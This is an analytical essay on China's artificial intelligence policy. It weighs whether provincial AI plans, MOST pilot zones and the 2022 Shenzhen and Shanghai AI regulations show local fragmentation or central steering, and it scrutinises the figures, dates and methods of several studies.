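# China's provincial AI plans, pilot zones and city regulations: fragmentation or central steering?

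## How does Beijing set AI goals, and what is left to provinces and cities?

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 national plan). It was China's first long-term plan devoted to AI and set targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. Most provinces have written their own AI plans. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) approved a number of cities as pilot zones to test AI applications and policies, and in 2022 Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first local regulations for the AI industry. Local regulations are passed by local people's congresses and are legally binding, while plans only set aims.

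Scholars disagree about who directs China's AI policy. Some see a fragmented system in which provinces and cities pursue their own interests under a national slogan. Others think Beijing steers by setting goals and limits, leaving the means to localities, and spreading or stopping what they try. Both sides draw on arguments about Chinese government that are decades older than the AI plans.

### Levels of government, money and careers

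Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh note in *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China* that China's constitution describes a unitary state. In law, provinces therefore hold only the powers that the centre gives them. The mainland has 31 provinces, counting the cities of Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Chongqing, which have provincial rank. Cities, counties and townships rank below the provinces. At each level a Communist Party secretary sets priorities for the territory and represents it in dealings with the levels above and below.

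Local governments do most of China's public spending on science and technology. In an essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, Jeffrey Ding, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, put their share at 48 per cent in 2007–2011 and 59 per cent in 2015–2016. It was 66.8 per cent in 2024, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Communiqué on National Expenditures on Science and Technology in 2024* (2025), and 66.1 per cent in 2025, or 871 billion yuan out of 1.32 trillion, according to Xinhua's *China's R&D spending up 8.2 pct in 2025* (2026).

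That looks less striking beside the rest of the budget. Liu's *2025年科学技术支出12062亿元* cites finance ministry figures for 2025 in which local governments spent 24.4 trillion yuan of the 28.7 trillion in general public spending, or 85 per cent, so Beijing plays a larger part in science than in most of what the state does. The figures don't separate out AI, and they show which level of government spent the money rather than which raised it. Local budgets rely heavily on transfers from the centre.

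Whatever localities spend, their leaders' careers depend on superiors. The Party appoints and dismisses provincial governors, and Blanchard and Shleifer (2000), in *Federalism with and without Political Centralization*, built a small model around that fact to explain why local governments in China helped new firms while those in Russia obstructed them. Let y be the extra revenue that growth brings, a the share of it that the local government keeps, and b what local officials gain by shielding old firms or taking bribes. Let p be the chance that officials keep their posts if they foster growth, divided by the chance that they keep them if they block it. Officials then choose growth when

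p × a × y > b

Beijing can influence local governments by letting them keep more revenue and by controlling appointments. Blanchard and Shleifer cite estimates that Chinese provinces kept about 80% of additional revenue and local governments in Russia about 10%, though these figures are for different levels of government. They put more weight on appointments. Russian governors were elected, and Moscow could do little to reward or punish them, while Chinese governors whose regions did well could hope for a post in the national government.

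### The 2017 national plan

The State Council set a goal for the technology and a target size for the industry for each of the plan's three dates. The core AI industry covers firms whose main business is AI, and the related industries are the wider group that uses it. The figures below come from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by a group of specialists in Chinese technology policy.

| Year | Technical ambition | Core AI industry | Related industries |
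|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with globally advanced levels | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory, some technologies world-leading | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

These are national totals, and the list of objectives does not break them down by province. The State Council said little about who would do what. A leading small group, a committee of senior officials, would coordinate the work. MOST would run the major research programmes with other ministries and house an AI Plan Implementation Office. The State Council left the choice of responsible units, the schedules and the yearly implementation plans for later. It named no sum in the chapter on resources, but told officials to make full use of existing funds and research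 bases and to draw in private capital.

The closing chapter mentions localities in connection with trials. The centre was to strengthen its guidance of these trials and "quickly summarize and disseminate replicable experiences and methods". That is close to a definition of central steering, but the stated intention does not prove that the centre followed through. Beijing has kept to the same form since. ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* describes the later "AI Plus" plan as another high-level roadmap that ministries have to turn into measures.

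### From a national goal to a local subsidy

In *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (MacroPolo, 2018), Matt Sheehan explained how such a general document could set off thousands of local projects. He contrasted it with China's high-speed rail network, which central officials planned and state-owned firms largely built, laying 13,670 miles of track in a decade for around $360 billion. In AI, the capable actors were private companies, and ministries could not design the result in advance. Sheehan therefore called the plan a "wish list".

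In English translation, the strategic objectives take up 530 words and the "focus tasks" 6,704. A mayor can do little with the goal of world leadership, but the tasks list hundreds of things to build, from maritime robots and parcel sorting to smart fisheries. Local officials depend on their superiors' evaluations for promotion, and once the State Council had endorsed AI, ambitious officials could use it to stand out. They choose the tasks that suit their territory and support them with the tools they control, chiefly subsidies, public procurement and demonstration projects. In Sheehan's examples, a branch of the Beijing police spent 2.75 million yuan on software that tracks people on security cameras, and a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund and offered 5 million yuan in research subsidies to each firm that set up there. This support brings firms customers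 and data, which attract start-ups and more research money.

The link to promotion is an inference. As Sheehan acknowledged, the Party does not publish its criteria for scoring officials, so outsiders don't know how much AI counts, and his examples don't establish why officials acted as they did. He also noted that Beijing took a far more top-down approach to AI chips and military uses. He expected waste, probably tens of billions of dollars, and thought both central and local leaders had accepted it.

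Later work is consistent with this account. MacroPolo mapped local projects and found that officials overwhelmingly backed specific applications and did little for basic research, as one would expect of people who need something to show their superiors. Local governments already had a way to fund such projects. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) counts an average of 238 new government venture funds a year between 2013 and 2018. Officials directed this system toward AI, and it reached inland regions with few private investors.

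Ding's two cases complicate the sequence, because Hangzhou and Hefei both had AI policies before the State Council issued its national plan in July 2017. That month, a science park in Hangzhou was offering AI talent 3 million yuan in settling expenses and 15 million in office subsidies. Hefei already had a cluster of speech-technology firms. After the plan, according to Ding's Nesta essay, the city and its province, Anhui, issued a flurry of new guidelines and aimed to spend 3.2 billion yuan on speech technology by 2020. Here the national plan seems to have sped up and added money to local efforts already under way. Announced sums can mislead, however. Ding notes that Tianjin's much-quoted $15 billion AI fund does not appear to have been annual, reserved for research, or actually spent.

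### Fragmented authoritarianism, federalism and central control

The fragmentation reading comes from a model of Chinese policymaking in the 1980s called fragmented authoritarianism. Kenneth Lieberthal summarised it in the introduction to Lieberthal and Lampton's *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (1992). He argued that authority is disjointed below the very top of the system. A project often involves several ministries and localities, none of which can give the others orders, so it needs the consent of all of them. The market reforms made authority more fragmented. Localities acquired money outside the central budget and grew less sensitive to demands from above, and leaders became slower to purge or demote people who argued for the losing side. The result was bargaining, by which Lieberthal meant negotiation over resources among units that can in effect veto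 one another.

He was careful not to overstate how widely the model applied. It allowed that leaders were by no means helpless. Its evidence came overwhelmingly from economic agencies, where foreign scholars had no systematic access to anyone of ministerial rank.

Weingast, Qian and Montinola argued in *Federalism, Chinese Style* that the reforms gave local governments primary control over their own economies, and that this arrangement became hard enough to reverse that it limited what the central government could do. In their account, competition for labour and capital pushed local governments to support business, but many also put up trade barriers because there was no adequate mechanism to police a common internal market. Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, extends this line of thought to AI and treats the 2017 national plan as an upgrade of initiatives that localities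 had already begun.

Centralists accept much of the description but dispute the cause. Blanchard and Shleifer argue that competition between Chinese localities produced growth because the Party could punish those who obstructed it, though they concede in a footnote that provinces still raised trade barriers. In *Beyond Fragmentation*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Monique Taylor and Jeremy Garlick argue that the fragmented authoritarianism model fit the 1980s and 1990s but no longer fits foreign policy under Xi Jinping. They propose "flexible authoritarianism", in which the leadership sets broad goals, its agents improvise within unwritten limits, and those who stray lose their positions. Their cases are drawn from areas such as energy diplomacy and island-building, so their model is only a hypothesis for AI policy. Khanal and colleagues also describe a middle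 position, the "tug-of-war" school, whose members see local officials as constantly testing how much Beijing will permit.

Part of the disagreement arises because "fragmentation" can mean two things. Vertical fragmentation means that provinces and cities pursue goals that differ from Beijing's. Horizontal fragmentation means that governments or ministries of the same rank duplicate or work against one another. Singer and Sheehan describe a horizontal contest between central agencies, in which the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, displaced MOST as the lead agency in technology oversight after 2020. Provinces can also duplicate one another's work because they are following Beijing's goals, so duplication alone is not evidence of defiance. According to DigiChina's *Forum* on the 15th Five-Year Plan, local governments raced to build data centres partly to hit national performance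 targets, often with little regard for whether the local grid could supply them.

### Timing, content and the response to correction

Fragmentation and central steering would both produce many local AI plans. A province pursuing its own interests will use a national slogan to ask for money and relabel existing work, while a province steered from the center will write plans because its superiors want them. An essay on smart cities in the same Nesta collection as Ding's describes central policy as nudging, and sometimes forcing, local governments to write plans that can later be used to assess progress and encourage competition. Distinguishing fragmentation from steering therefore requires looking beyond the number of plans to when localities wrote them, what they put in them, and what they did when Beijing objected.

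Fragmentation implies that some localities moved before Beijing and that their later plans continued old projects, while central steering implies a burst of plans after July 2017 with dates and targets borrowed from the national one. Early local plans are weaker evidence against steering than they seem, because Beijing can steer by letting localities experiment and then adopting what works. Some early plans may also have followed an earlier central signal. The central government's Internet Plus Action Plan of 2015 listed AI among 11 emerging growth sectors (Khanal et al.), so a provincial plan from 2016 might be a response to that. Timing supports fragmentation most clearly where a locality acted before any central document on the subject, or ignored one for years without consequences.

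The content of the plans is more informative, provided one separates goals from means. Central steering leaves the means open, so a coal province can put AI into mines and a port city can put it into shipping, but plans that drop or replace Beijing's goals are inconsistent with it. National security is a useful test because central leaders care about it but provinces gain little from it, and Khanal and colleagues find a gap there. Industry targets are harder to interpret. In Ding's Nesta essay, the local targets for the core AI industry in 2020 add up to 429 billion yuan, compared with 150 billion in the national plan. Provinces could have produced this total by ignoring the national target or by outbidding one another to please their superiors. Ding quotes an analysis of Made in China 2025, an earlier industrial programme, in which local authorities overstated their funds to signal compliance.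 The loose boundary between core and related industries can inflate the figure further.

How localities respond when Beijing corrects them is the closest thing to a direct test, because fragmentation and central steering predict opposite responses. If the system is vertically fragmented, localities told to stop will stall, bargain or carry on under another name, whereas if Beijing steers, they will change course and officials who refuse will suffer for it. In a well-known case of refusal, Premier Li Peng tried to take investment and financial powers back from the provinces, but the governor of Guangdong refused and many other governors followed him. This account comes from a passage by Weingast reproduced in the blog post *Chinese Style Federalism, 28th Dec., 2010* (2010). Taylor and Garlick would reply that Xi has since pulled power back to the centre.

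Applying the test to AI requires a clear objection from the central leadership, such as Xi's 2025 criticism of provinces that crowd into the same industries, and localities that would lose something by complying. It also requires ruling out other causes, because a city that has run out of money will stop building data centres whether or not Beijing asks it to.

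## Did the provincial plans follow Beijing or pursue local aims?

### Provincial plans before July 2017

Many provinces had AI plans before the State Council issued its own in July 2017. Zeng, citing the Chinese research firm Yiou, reports that 14 provinces issued 20 AI plans in the two preceding years, 11 in 2015 and nine in 2016. All 14 issued more after July 2017. In his view, many of these later plans continued or lightly modified the earlier ones, and the provinces relabelled them to get central support for work they were already doing. He calls this tactic "old wine in a new bottle", and it is the main evidence for his claim that the national plan upgraded local initiatives.

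The count depends on what qualifies as an AI plan. Zeng names only one early plan, Guangdong's Intelligent Manufacturing Development Plan of February 2016. Beijing had already promoted intelligent manufacturing in Made in China 2025 and AI in the Internet Plus plan, both from 2015, so Guangdong may well have been following its lead. Zeng also traces provincial AI plans back to 2009 and says many predate the central government's 2012 internet of things policy. But a policy on networked devices is an odd comparison for AI plans, and using it suggests that he defines them very broadly. He doesn't compare the texts of the early and later plans, so the relabelling is plausible but not demonstrated.

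Even if Zeng is right about the sequence, it is mainly evidence against the idea, common among Western analysts when he wrote, that Beijing commands a unified national effort. It is weaker evidence against central steering, which can work through local experiments. In Zeng's own example, the city of Wuxi courted Chinese entrepreneurs returning from abroad, other cities copied it, and the central government then made talent recruitment a national policy.

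### The rush after the national plan

Provinces moved quickly after July 2017. MERICS, a German research institute on China, counted 18 provinces and municipalities with AI plans by mid-April 2018 and saw this as top-down policy at "top speed". According to Nesta, more than 20 provinces had issued at least 30 AI policies by the end of 2018.

Officials also borrowed from the national text. Jiangsu's industry commission (江苏省经济和信息化委员会) opened its *江苏省新一代人工智能产业发展实施意见* (2018) by stating that it was implementing the State Council's plan and a three-year plan from the industry ministry. Shanghai also cited the State Council's plan and set its goals for 2020 and 2030, two of the three national dates. The city of Beijing went further than the State Council, promising world-leading results in some key technologies by 2020 rather than 2025, in a guideline reproduced by 斯百德产业政策研究院 (2022), an industrial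 policy research institute.

Khanal and colleagues collected 580 AI policy documents that provincial governments issued between 2017 and 2022, and found long-term plans that cite the national one in 24 of the 31 provinces. Hainan, Hebei, Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Shanxi, Tibet and Xinjiang still had none in May 2023, almost six years after the national plan, and the study reports no penalty for this. Hebei nonetheless issued nine AI policies and Inner Mongolia eight.

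To find out what the fast adopters had in common, Khanal and colleagues used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, a method for small numbers of cases. They considered the strength of a province's AI companies, the strength of its universities and research institutes, its income per head, and its political authority. They measured authority by how many full members of the Party's Central Committee were born, studied or worked in the province. For each of these conditions, and for speed of adoption, they ranked the provinces and converted the ranks into scores between 0 and 1, where 1 means that a province clearly belongs to a group, such as provinces with strong companies. They then looked for combinations of conditions whose members nearly always belonged to the fast group as well. An inclusion score measures how consistently this holds. It is calculated by taking the smaller of each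 province's combination score and speed score, adding these up, and dividing by the sum of the combination scores.

One combination passed, with an inclusion score of 0.856. It pairs strong companies and high political authority with weak universities, and it fits Anhui, Fujian, Guangdong and Shandong. However, the fastest adopters in the study's table, Guizhou at 70 days and Jiangxi at 81, are not among these four provinces. Guangdong and Anhui, which are, rank 13th and 18th out of 24 for speed, both in the slower half. The result therefore describes Shandong and Fujian reasonably well but explains little about the other provinces.

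Khanal and colleagues also measured how extensively provinces acted by counting their AI policies and the kinds of instrument they used, such as grants, training or permits. Fujian, Anhui and Shandong again fit the combinations they found for both measures. Tianjin and Hubei also fit those for the number of policies, and Shaanxi fits those for the range of instruments. Shanghai had the most policies, 31, but fits neither combination for the number of policies.

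Guangxi is another exception. It is one of the poorest provinces and scores low on all four conditions, but it adopted a plan within 251 days, issued 20 policies and used all five kinds of instrument. Its leaders hoped AI would bring business with Southeast Asia, and in 2019 they hosted the first China-ASEAN AI summit. This local aim was compatible with Beijing's wish for closer digital ties with the region.

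Some of the dates behind the speed result are doubtful. Khanal and colleagues write that Anhui issued its plan on 28 July 2020, 623 days after the national plan of 8 July 2017, but the two dates are 1,116 days apart. News reports fit neither figure. Xinhua Silk Road's *E China Anhui releases a new-generation AI industry plan* (2018) reported the plan on 12 June 2018, with a target of 15 billion yuan for 2020. In mid-2018, China Banking News reported the same target, plus 100 billion yuan for associated sectors. Both figures match those Khanal and colleagues list for Anhui. The province therefore probably took no more than 339 days, which would move it from 18th place to 13th if the other dates are right.

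The study may date some adoptions too late. It has Tianjin adopting in 2020, but the city had already cited the national plan by name in 天津市人民政府办公厅's *天津市加快推进智能科技产业发展总体行动计划* (2017), a programme running to 2020 with an outlook to 2025. Its figure of 412 days for Shanghai points to late summer 2018, while Zeng dates the city's opinions on AI to 2017. It puts the city of Beijing last, in May 2023, but China Daily's *Beijing’s AI industry to reach advanced level by 2020* (2017) covered the guideline mentioned above in December 2017. Leaving out that guideline is defensible, since it looks ahead only to 2020 and doesn't name the national plan.

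These dates affect another finding by Khanal and colleagues, who report that provinces with greater capacities took longer to adopt plans. They suggest that poorer provinces copied the central text while richer ones adapted it to their needs. Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin are three of the five richest provinces in their table. If all three acted in 2017, they belong among the first ten adopters, and the evidence that rich provinces took longer is much weaker.

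### Growth at home, rivalry abroad

The content of the plans better supports the view that provinces had their own aims. Khanal and colleagues counted 14 mentions of international competition or competitiveness, eight of national security and 11 of defence in the 2017 national plan. They counted 11, four and 14 in all the provincial plans combined, which is less than one mention of each per plan. Many of the references to defence come from provinces with large military industries, such as Shaanxi, Jilin and Sichuan, which hoped to sell to those industries or build on them. Provincial officials wrote mostly about growth. Anhui's officials justified their plan by pointing to competition from other Chinese provinces that already had one.

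These raw counts depend on which document is chosen to represent each province. Khanal and colleagues list the city of Beijing among those that never use the terms, but its 2017 guideline calls for moving AI quickly into defence innovation. More importantly, a province that doesn't mention a goal doesn't necessarily oppose it. Provinces have no armed forces or foreign policy, so one would expect them to leave defence to the centre even in a tightly steered system. Beijing also wanted economic growth and set numerical targets for it. The word counts show that provincial leaders had different motives from the State Council, but this amounts to vertical fragmentation only if those motives led them to do things that Beijing did not want.

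Basic research is a fairer test of whether provinces followed central goals, because they fund universities and could have helped. The State Council wanted major breakthroughs in AI theory by 2025. According to Khanal and colleagues, provincial plans contain far more about applications, services and companies than about theory or core algorithms, and where they mention basic research they tend to mean applied or cutting-edge work. Yunnan, for instance, promised "applied basic research". Provinces thus neglected a central goal that offered them little quick return. But Beijing and Shanghai, which have many of the country's best universities, both set out detailed programmes of basic research in 2017, including work on brain-inspired computing. This division of labour may have been sensible, but there is no sign that the central government planned it.

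### The targets for 2020

The provinces' combined targets for the core AI industry in 2020 far exceeded the national target of 150 billion yuan. Two counts break the total down by province, in billions of yuan, but they differ.

| Province | Khanal and colleagues | Zeng |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 112 (interpolated) | 50 |
| Shanghai | 100 | 100 |
| Guangdong | 50 | 50 |
| Sichuan | 50 | 50 |
| Zhejiang | 34 (interpolated) | 50 (for 2022) |
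| Chongqing | 34 (interpolated) | – |
| Anhui | 15 | 15 |
| Hubei | 10 (interpolated) | – |
| Hunan | 8 | 10 (for 2021) |
| Liaoning | 6 | 6 |
| Jilin | 5 | 5 |
| Heilongjiang | 5 | 5 |
| Guangxi | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **432** | **344** |

By the higher count, 13 provinces aimed for almost three times the national figure, and Beijing and Shanghai alone exceeded it with 212 billion. That total includes 112 billion for Beijing in 2020, a target the city never published. Khanal and colleagues calculated it from a later year's target using a growth rate. They date the city's plan to 2023, so if that plan is the source, they calculated a target for a year that had already passed. Zeng's figure of 50 billion matches a target for the city's main science park in China Daily's *Zhongguancun* (2017). With that figure, Beijing and Shanghai's combined target is 150 billion, equal to the national one.

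Shanghai's 100 billion target isn't quite comparable either, because it covers "key" AI industries rather than core ones, including 30 billion for smart driving and 20 billion each for robots and smart hardware. Without Shanghai and the four interpolated figures, the remaining eight provinces' targets add up to 142 billion, slightly less than the national target. The exact multiple therefore means little, but the provincial targets did exceed the national one, since those eight provinces don't include Beijing, Shanghai, Zhejiang or Jiangsu, where much of the industry was.

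Zeng sees the totals as evidence of disorderly competition. Provinces offered similar tax breaks, cheap rents and subsidies to attract the same companies and engineers, and nobody reconciled their ambitions. An AI expert at a Chinese university told him that national planning can help prevent this, but in practice there is often "irrational competition driven by GDP targets".

The other interpretation is that provinces set high targets in response to Beijing. The State Council set a minimum, asking for *more than* 150 billion. If the plan was above all a signal that promoting AI would be rewarded, as MacroPolo argued, officials had good reason to promise a lot, and their combined targets would naturally exceed that minimum. MERICS also saw provincial targets well above the national ones as part of a top-down push. Guangdong's targets fit this interpretation rather well, since officials could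 have set them as shares of Beijing's. Its 50 billion for the core industry is a third of the national minimum, and its 300 billion for associated industries is close to a third of the national trillion.

The two interpretations are compatible. The most likely explanation seems to be that provinces responded eagerly to a central signal without coordinating with one another. This is horizontal fragmentation, since nobody matched the provincial targets to one another, but not vertical fragmentation, because a province that promises more than Beijing's minimum isn't defying Beijing.

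It is also unclear how seriously anyone took the numbers. One widely cited report put the core industry at 57 billion yuan nationwide in 2019, and most forecasts for 2020 that Zeng found were well below 150 billion. China Daily's *AI a new growth engine for Beijing* gives 95 billion for that city alone in the first half of 2020, evidently using a broader definition. One of Zeng's interviewees saw no need to worry about the targets because, unlike in poverty relief, "there is no pass line". Targets are easy to set when officials can meet them by redefining the industry, so they are poor evidence of what provinces intended to do.

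The gap was smaller for 2025. Eight provinces' targets for the core AI industry totaled 704 billion yuan, compared with a national target of 400 billion. Their targets for associated industries totaled 4.67 trillion yuan, below the national target of 5 trillion. Fewer provinces gave figures, so the smaller gap doesn't show that they had become less ambitious.

### How AI policies changed after the first plans

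*Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026) examines how Chinese policies change after a government first sets them out. The researchers paired earlier and later paragraphs from policy documents and asked whether both concern the same policy and, if so, whether the later one continues, broadens, narrows or reverses the earlier one. Experts labelled 1,000 pairs by hand, and the researchers used these to train a language model, which then classified about 66,000 pairs on AI policy from 1980 to 2024.

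The later text in each pair changed the policy in 9.7 per cent of cases at the national level, 7.6 per cent at the ministerial level and 1.6 per cent at the provincial level. Nearly all these changes expanded the policy. At first sight, the central government appears to revise AI policy while the provinces keep their existing policies.

However, 84.3 per cent of the central government's paragraph pairs and 93.7 per cent of the provinces' were unrelated, so they can't show either continuity or change. Among the related pairs, the later text changed the policy in about half of the central cases and a quarter of the provincial ones. On this measure, central policy still changed more often, but by a factor of two instead of five or six.

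A low rate of change does not show that provinces followed Beijing, because Chang and colleagues did not measure whether provincial policies departed from Beijing's. Many of the document pairs they compared were successive texts from the same agency, and under their coding rules two texts on the same topic from different levels of government generally count as unrelated. A province that wrote its own AI policy in 2018 and reissued it unchanged each year, ignoring every later instruction from Beijing, would therefore score as perfectly consistent, while rewriting the policy whenever Beijing did would count as change.

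The rate ranges from 15.5 per cent in Anhui to 0.5 per cent in Jilin. These differences are hard to interpret because Chang and colleagues don't report how many pairs in each province were related. Anhui may revise its policies more often, or its documents may be easier to match. Jilin also lowers the provincial average considerably, since it supplies 17,112 of the 62,378 provincial pairs, over a quarter, compared with 477 from Anhui. Without Jilin, the provincial rate would be about 2 per cent.

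The classifier is moderately reliable, as are the people it learned from. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.524 between the model and the expert labels and 0.527 between two human coders. The model chose the experts' label for roughly 63 per cent of the 1,000 pairs. In the 20 cases where both coders thought a policy had continued, broadened or narrowed, they agreed on which only seven times. On 117 deliberately difficult pairs that one coder relabelled under a stricter definition of "related", kappa for the trained models fell to between 0.07 and 0.17. Errors matter most for the provinces, where the model finds a change in only 1.6 per cent of pairs. If it wrongly reported a change in one pair out of a hundred, those errors would account for well over half of the changes it reports.

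## What could cities decide in the pilot zones and the 2022 regulations?

The pilot zones and the local regulations of 2022 are better evidence of how much Beijing let local officials decide than the provincial plans are, because cities created them within limits that central authorities had set. The plans mainly show what local officials hoped to achieve.

### How a city became a pilot zone

MOST's *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2019) set the terms for becoming a pilot zone. Any city at prefecture level or above could apply, and so could a few counties with strong AI industries. An applicant needed high-level AI research institutes, data and cloud centres and, in principle, a national high-tech zone. Its core AI industry had to exceed 5 billion yuan, which was the 2020 target for the whole of Jilin province and also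 for Heilongjiang. Its related industries had to exceed 20 billion. It also needed to have an AI plan, a special AI fund and a body or mechanism for promoting AI already in place.

The city drafted its own plan for the zone and the province reviewed it. MOST then had experts assess the plan, and also considered the balance between regions before deciding. In its plan, the city committed to demonstrating AI in fields such as farming and elderly care, testing policies on data, intellectual property and tax, and running long-term studies of how AI changes jobs and incomes. Local governments had to invest more money. MOST promised to help with "policies and resources" but named no sum, so cities probably paid most of the costs.

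MOST reviewed the zones lightly. Each December the city sent it an annual report through the province, and MOST would evaluate the zone "in due course". The 2019 guidelines contain no pass mark and no procedure for taking the title away. MOST had more control over which applicants it admitted and which local practices it recommended to the rest of the country. It could also change the scheme's purpose. In September 2020, when at least 11 zones already existed, it replaced the guidelines with a revised version (2020) that directed zones towards solving major problems in AI research and commercialisation.

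CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists those 11 zones in *China Creates National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zones* (2020). The city of Beijing came first, in February 2019, and Shanghai followed in May, both before MOST had published its guidelines. Hangzhou, Hefei, Shenzhen and Tianjin joined in October, and Deqing, a county near Hangzhou, in November. MOST approved Chengdu, Chongqing, Jinan and Xi'an in January 2020. There were 15 zones by March 2021. The total seems to have stopped at 18 after Harbin, Shenyang and Zhengzhou joined in December 2021, slightly short of the goal of about 20 by 2023.

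MOST did not have to impose much on Hefei. According to CSET, the ministry's approval notice singled out the city's strengths in intelligent speech and robotics and its concentration of experts. Hefei's speech-technology cluster was older than the 2017 national plan, so MOST was endorsing an existing specialism. Deqing's notice mentioned self-driving cars, smart agriculture and the use of AI in county government. Cities could choose their means, as one would expect under central steering, but only if they had already done much of what Beijing wanted.

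### Two ministries with similar zones

MIIT, the industry ministry, runs its own AI zone programme, and each of its first eight zones included a city that also had a MOST zone. Fudan University notes that in Shanghai, MIIT backed a zone in the Pudong New Area while MOST backed one for the city.

This looks like horizontal fragmentation at the centre. The first task in MOST's guidelines is to demonstrate applications, starting with manufacturing, which is MIIT's field, so the two ministries gave similar titles to the same places. In principle they could have divided the work, with MOST testing technology and policy and MIIT putting AI into industry. There is little sign that they worked against each other, however, and local governments seem happy to have both titles. A draft AI regulation that Jiangsu's legislature reviewed in July 2026 supports both kinds of zone.

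### Did anything spread from the zones to the country?

The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann calls China's combination of local trials and central control "experimentation under hierarchy". Local officials supply ideas by trying policies in one place, the "point", and national leaders decide whether to extend them to the whole country, the "surface". Wu quotes Heilmann in *Techno-Federalism* (2025) and gives the example of China's Company Law, which grew out of trials in Shanghai and Shenzhen.

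MOST designed its zones the same way. Each zone was to propose practices that others could adopt, and MOST was to refine them and promote them as national examples. No national AI rule clearly began in a pilot zone, perhaps partly because MOST ran the zones while the Cyberspace Administration wrote the main AI rules. Wu writes that since 2019 China has tested its technology regulations locally before scaling them up, but the article he cites for this is a study of energy use.

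Economists have also asked whether the zones changed the cities themselves. Lin and Yang, the authors of the energy study, credit the zones with better use of green energy. Evaluations of this kind usually compare the change in zone cities with the change elsewhere:

effect = (zone cities after − zone cities before) − (other cities after − other cities before)

The subtraction removes any constant gap between the two groups, such as Shenzhen starting out richer than most cities, but the result will still mislead if Shenzhen would have grown faster anyway. MOST selected cities that already had large AI industries, good universities and money set aside for AI, which one would expect to pull ahead during an AI boom. Researchers can look for similar cities outside the scheme, but hardly any resemble Beijing or Shanghai. Because the two programmes overlap, a study may also credit MOST's zones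 with something that MIIT's achieved. A positive result is therefore weak evidence that the title itself made a difference.

### Shenzhen's and Shanghai's regulations

On 30 August 2022 the standing committee of the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress passed the *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* (2022), China's first law for the AI industry at any level of government. Its Shanghai counterpart passed the *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence* (2022) on 22 September, and these took effect a month before Shenzhen's.

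| | Shenzhen | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 November 2022 | 1 October 2022 |
| Legal status | Special economic zone regulation | Ordinary local regulation |
| Data | City opens a public data platform; anyone passing on personal data must remove identifiers, unless other law provides otherwise | City publishes and updates a list of open data and supports trade through the Shanghai Data Exchange |
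| Computing | City encourages institutions to build and share computing power | City plans public computing and ensures that smaller firms have access |
| New products | Trials of low-risk products that have no Chinese standard but meet advanced international ones | City explores "sandboxes", or supervised trials under adapted rules |
| High-risk AI | Assessment and risk warning in advance | Official list and compliance review |
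| Other AI | Disclosure in advance, tracking afterwards | Disclosure in advance, control afterwards |
| Ethics body | Committee that issues guidance and supervises firms | Expert committee that drafts guidelines, assesses risks and advises |
| Explaining algorithms | Required where the public interest is involved | Encouraged where the public interest is involved |
| Breaches | Penalties under existing national law | Departments may list minor offences that go unpunished |

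The two cities define AI in almost the same way, as the use of computers to imitate or extend human intelligence by perceiving surroundings and acquiring and using knowledge. Both also count industries that only apply AI as part of the AI industry. Shenzhen took its definition partly from the 2017 national plan. In their official explanation, the city's lawmakers admitted that China had no unified statistics for the industry and that regions counted AI firms and their output differently. This is another reason to distrust the provincial targets. The lawmakers told city departments to draw up a local standard.

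The main legal difference is that Shenzhen, as a special economic zone, can depart from the details of national law as long as it respects the principles, while an ordinary local regulation can't contradict national law at all. In the Chinese originals, Shenzhen bases its regulations on the "basic principles" of national laws and regulations, while Shanghai bases its own on the laws and regulations themselves. The English translation of Shenzhen's regulations omits the phrase "basic principles".

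Shenzhen's AI regulations, China's first AI law, were partly an assignment from Beijing. In October 2020 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council used a reform plan to tell the city to take the lead in exploring AI and other new fields. Shenzhen's lawmakers cited that plan as a reason for legislating, and added that the regulations would support the city's pilot zone.

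The city also used its freedom cautiously. A 2021 draft encouraged hospitals to simplify their reviews to approve trial AI products faster, The Star reported in *Shenzhen, China's Silicon Valley, plans to turbocharge local AI development* (2021). The legislature dropped this provision from the final text, according to the South China Morning Post's *Shenzhen aims to be China's artificial intelligence hub*. It kept a milder version, under which the city encourages hospitals to recognise one another's ethics reviews of clinical trials and accepts inspection reports from laboratories that national regulators have approved. The deletion may reflect pressure from Beijing, but the city's own lawmakers could equally have had doubts about loosening medical checks.

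### What is binding

Much of both regulations directs city departments to support, encourage or explore something, which gives a company little that it could demand in court. Some duties on officials are firmer. Shenzhen's industry bureau must publish a report every year on how it carried out the city's AI plan, and both cities must set up their ethics bodies. But the bureau that promotes Shenzhen's AI industry also handles the ethics committee's daily work, so the committee may not supervise firms very independently.

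Shenzhen and Shanghai also ban AI products that endanger national security, invade privacy, discriminate by race or sex, or use algorithms to cheat consumers. But Shenzhen creates no fines of its own. It punishes offenders under the Civil Code and national laws on security, personal data and consumer rights, so its bans add little to what national law could already punish. Shenzhen's duty to explain algorithms goes further than Shanghai's, but carries no specific penalty.

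The risk tiers are the most ambitious and least finished part of both regulations. Neither city's article on the tiers defines what makes an AI product high-risk, and both articles leave the detailed procedures to later measures by the city government. A company therefore can't tell from the regulations alone which tier its product belongs in.

### Do localities promote while Beijing controls?

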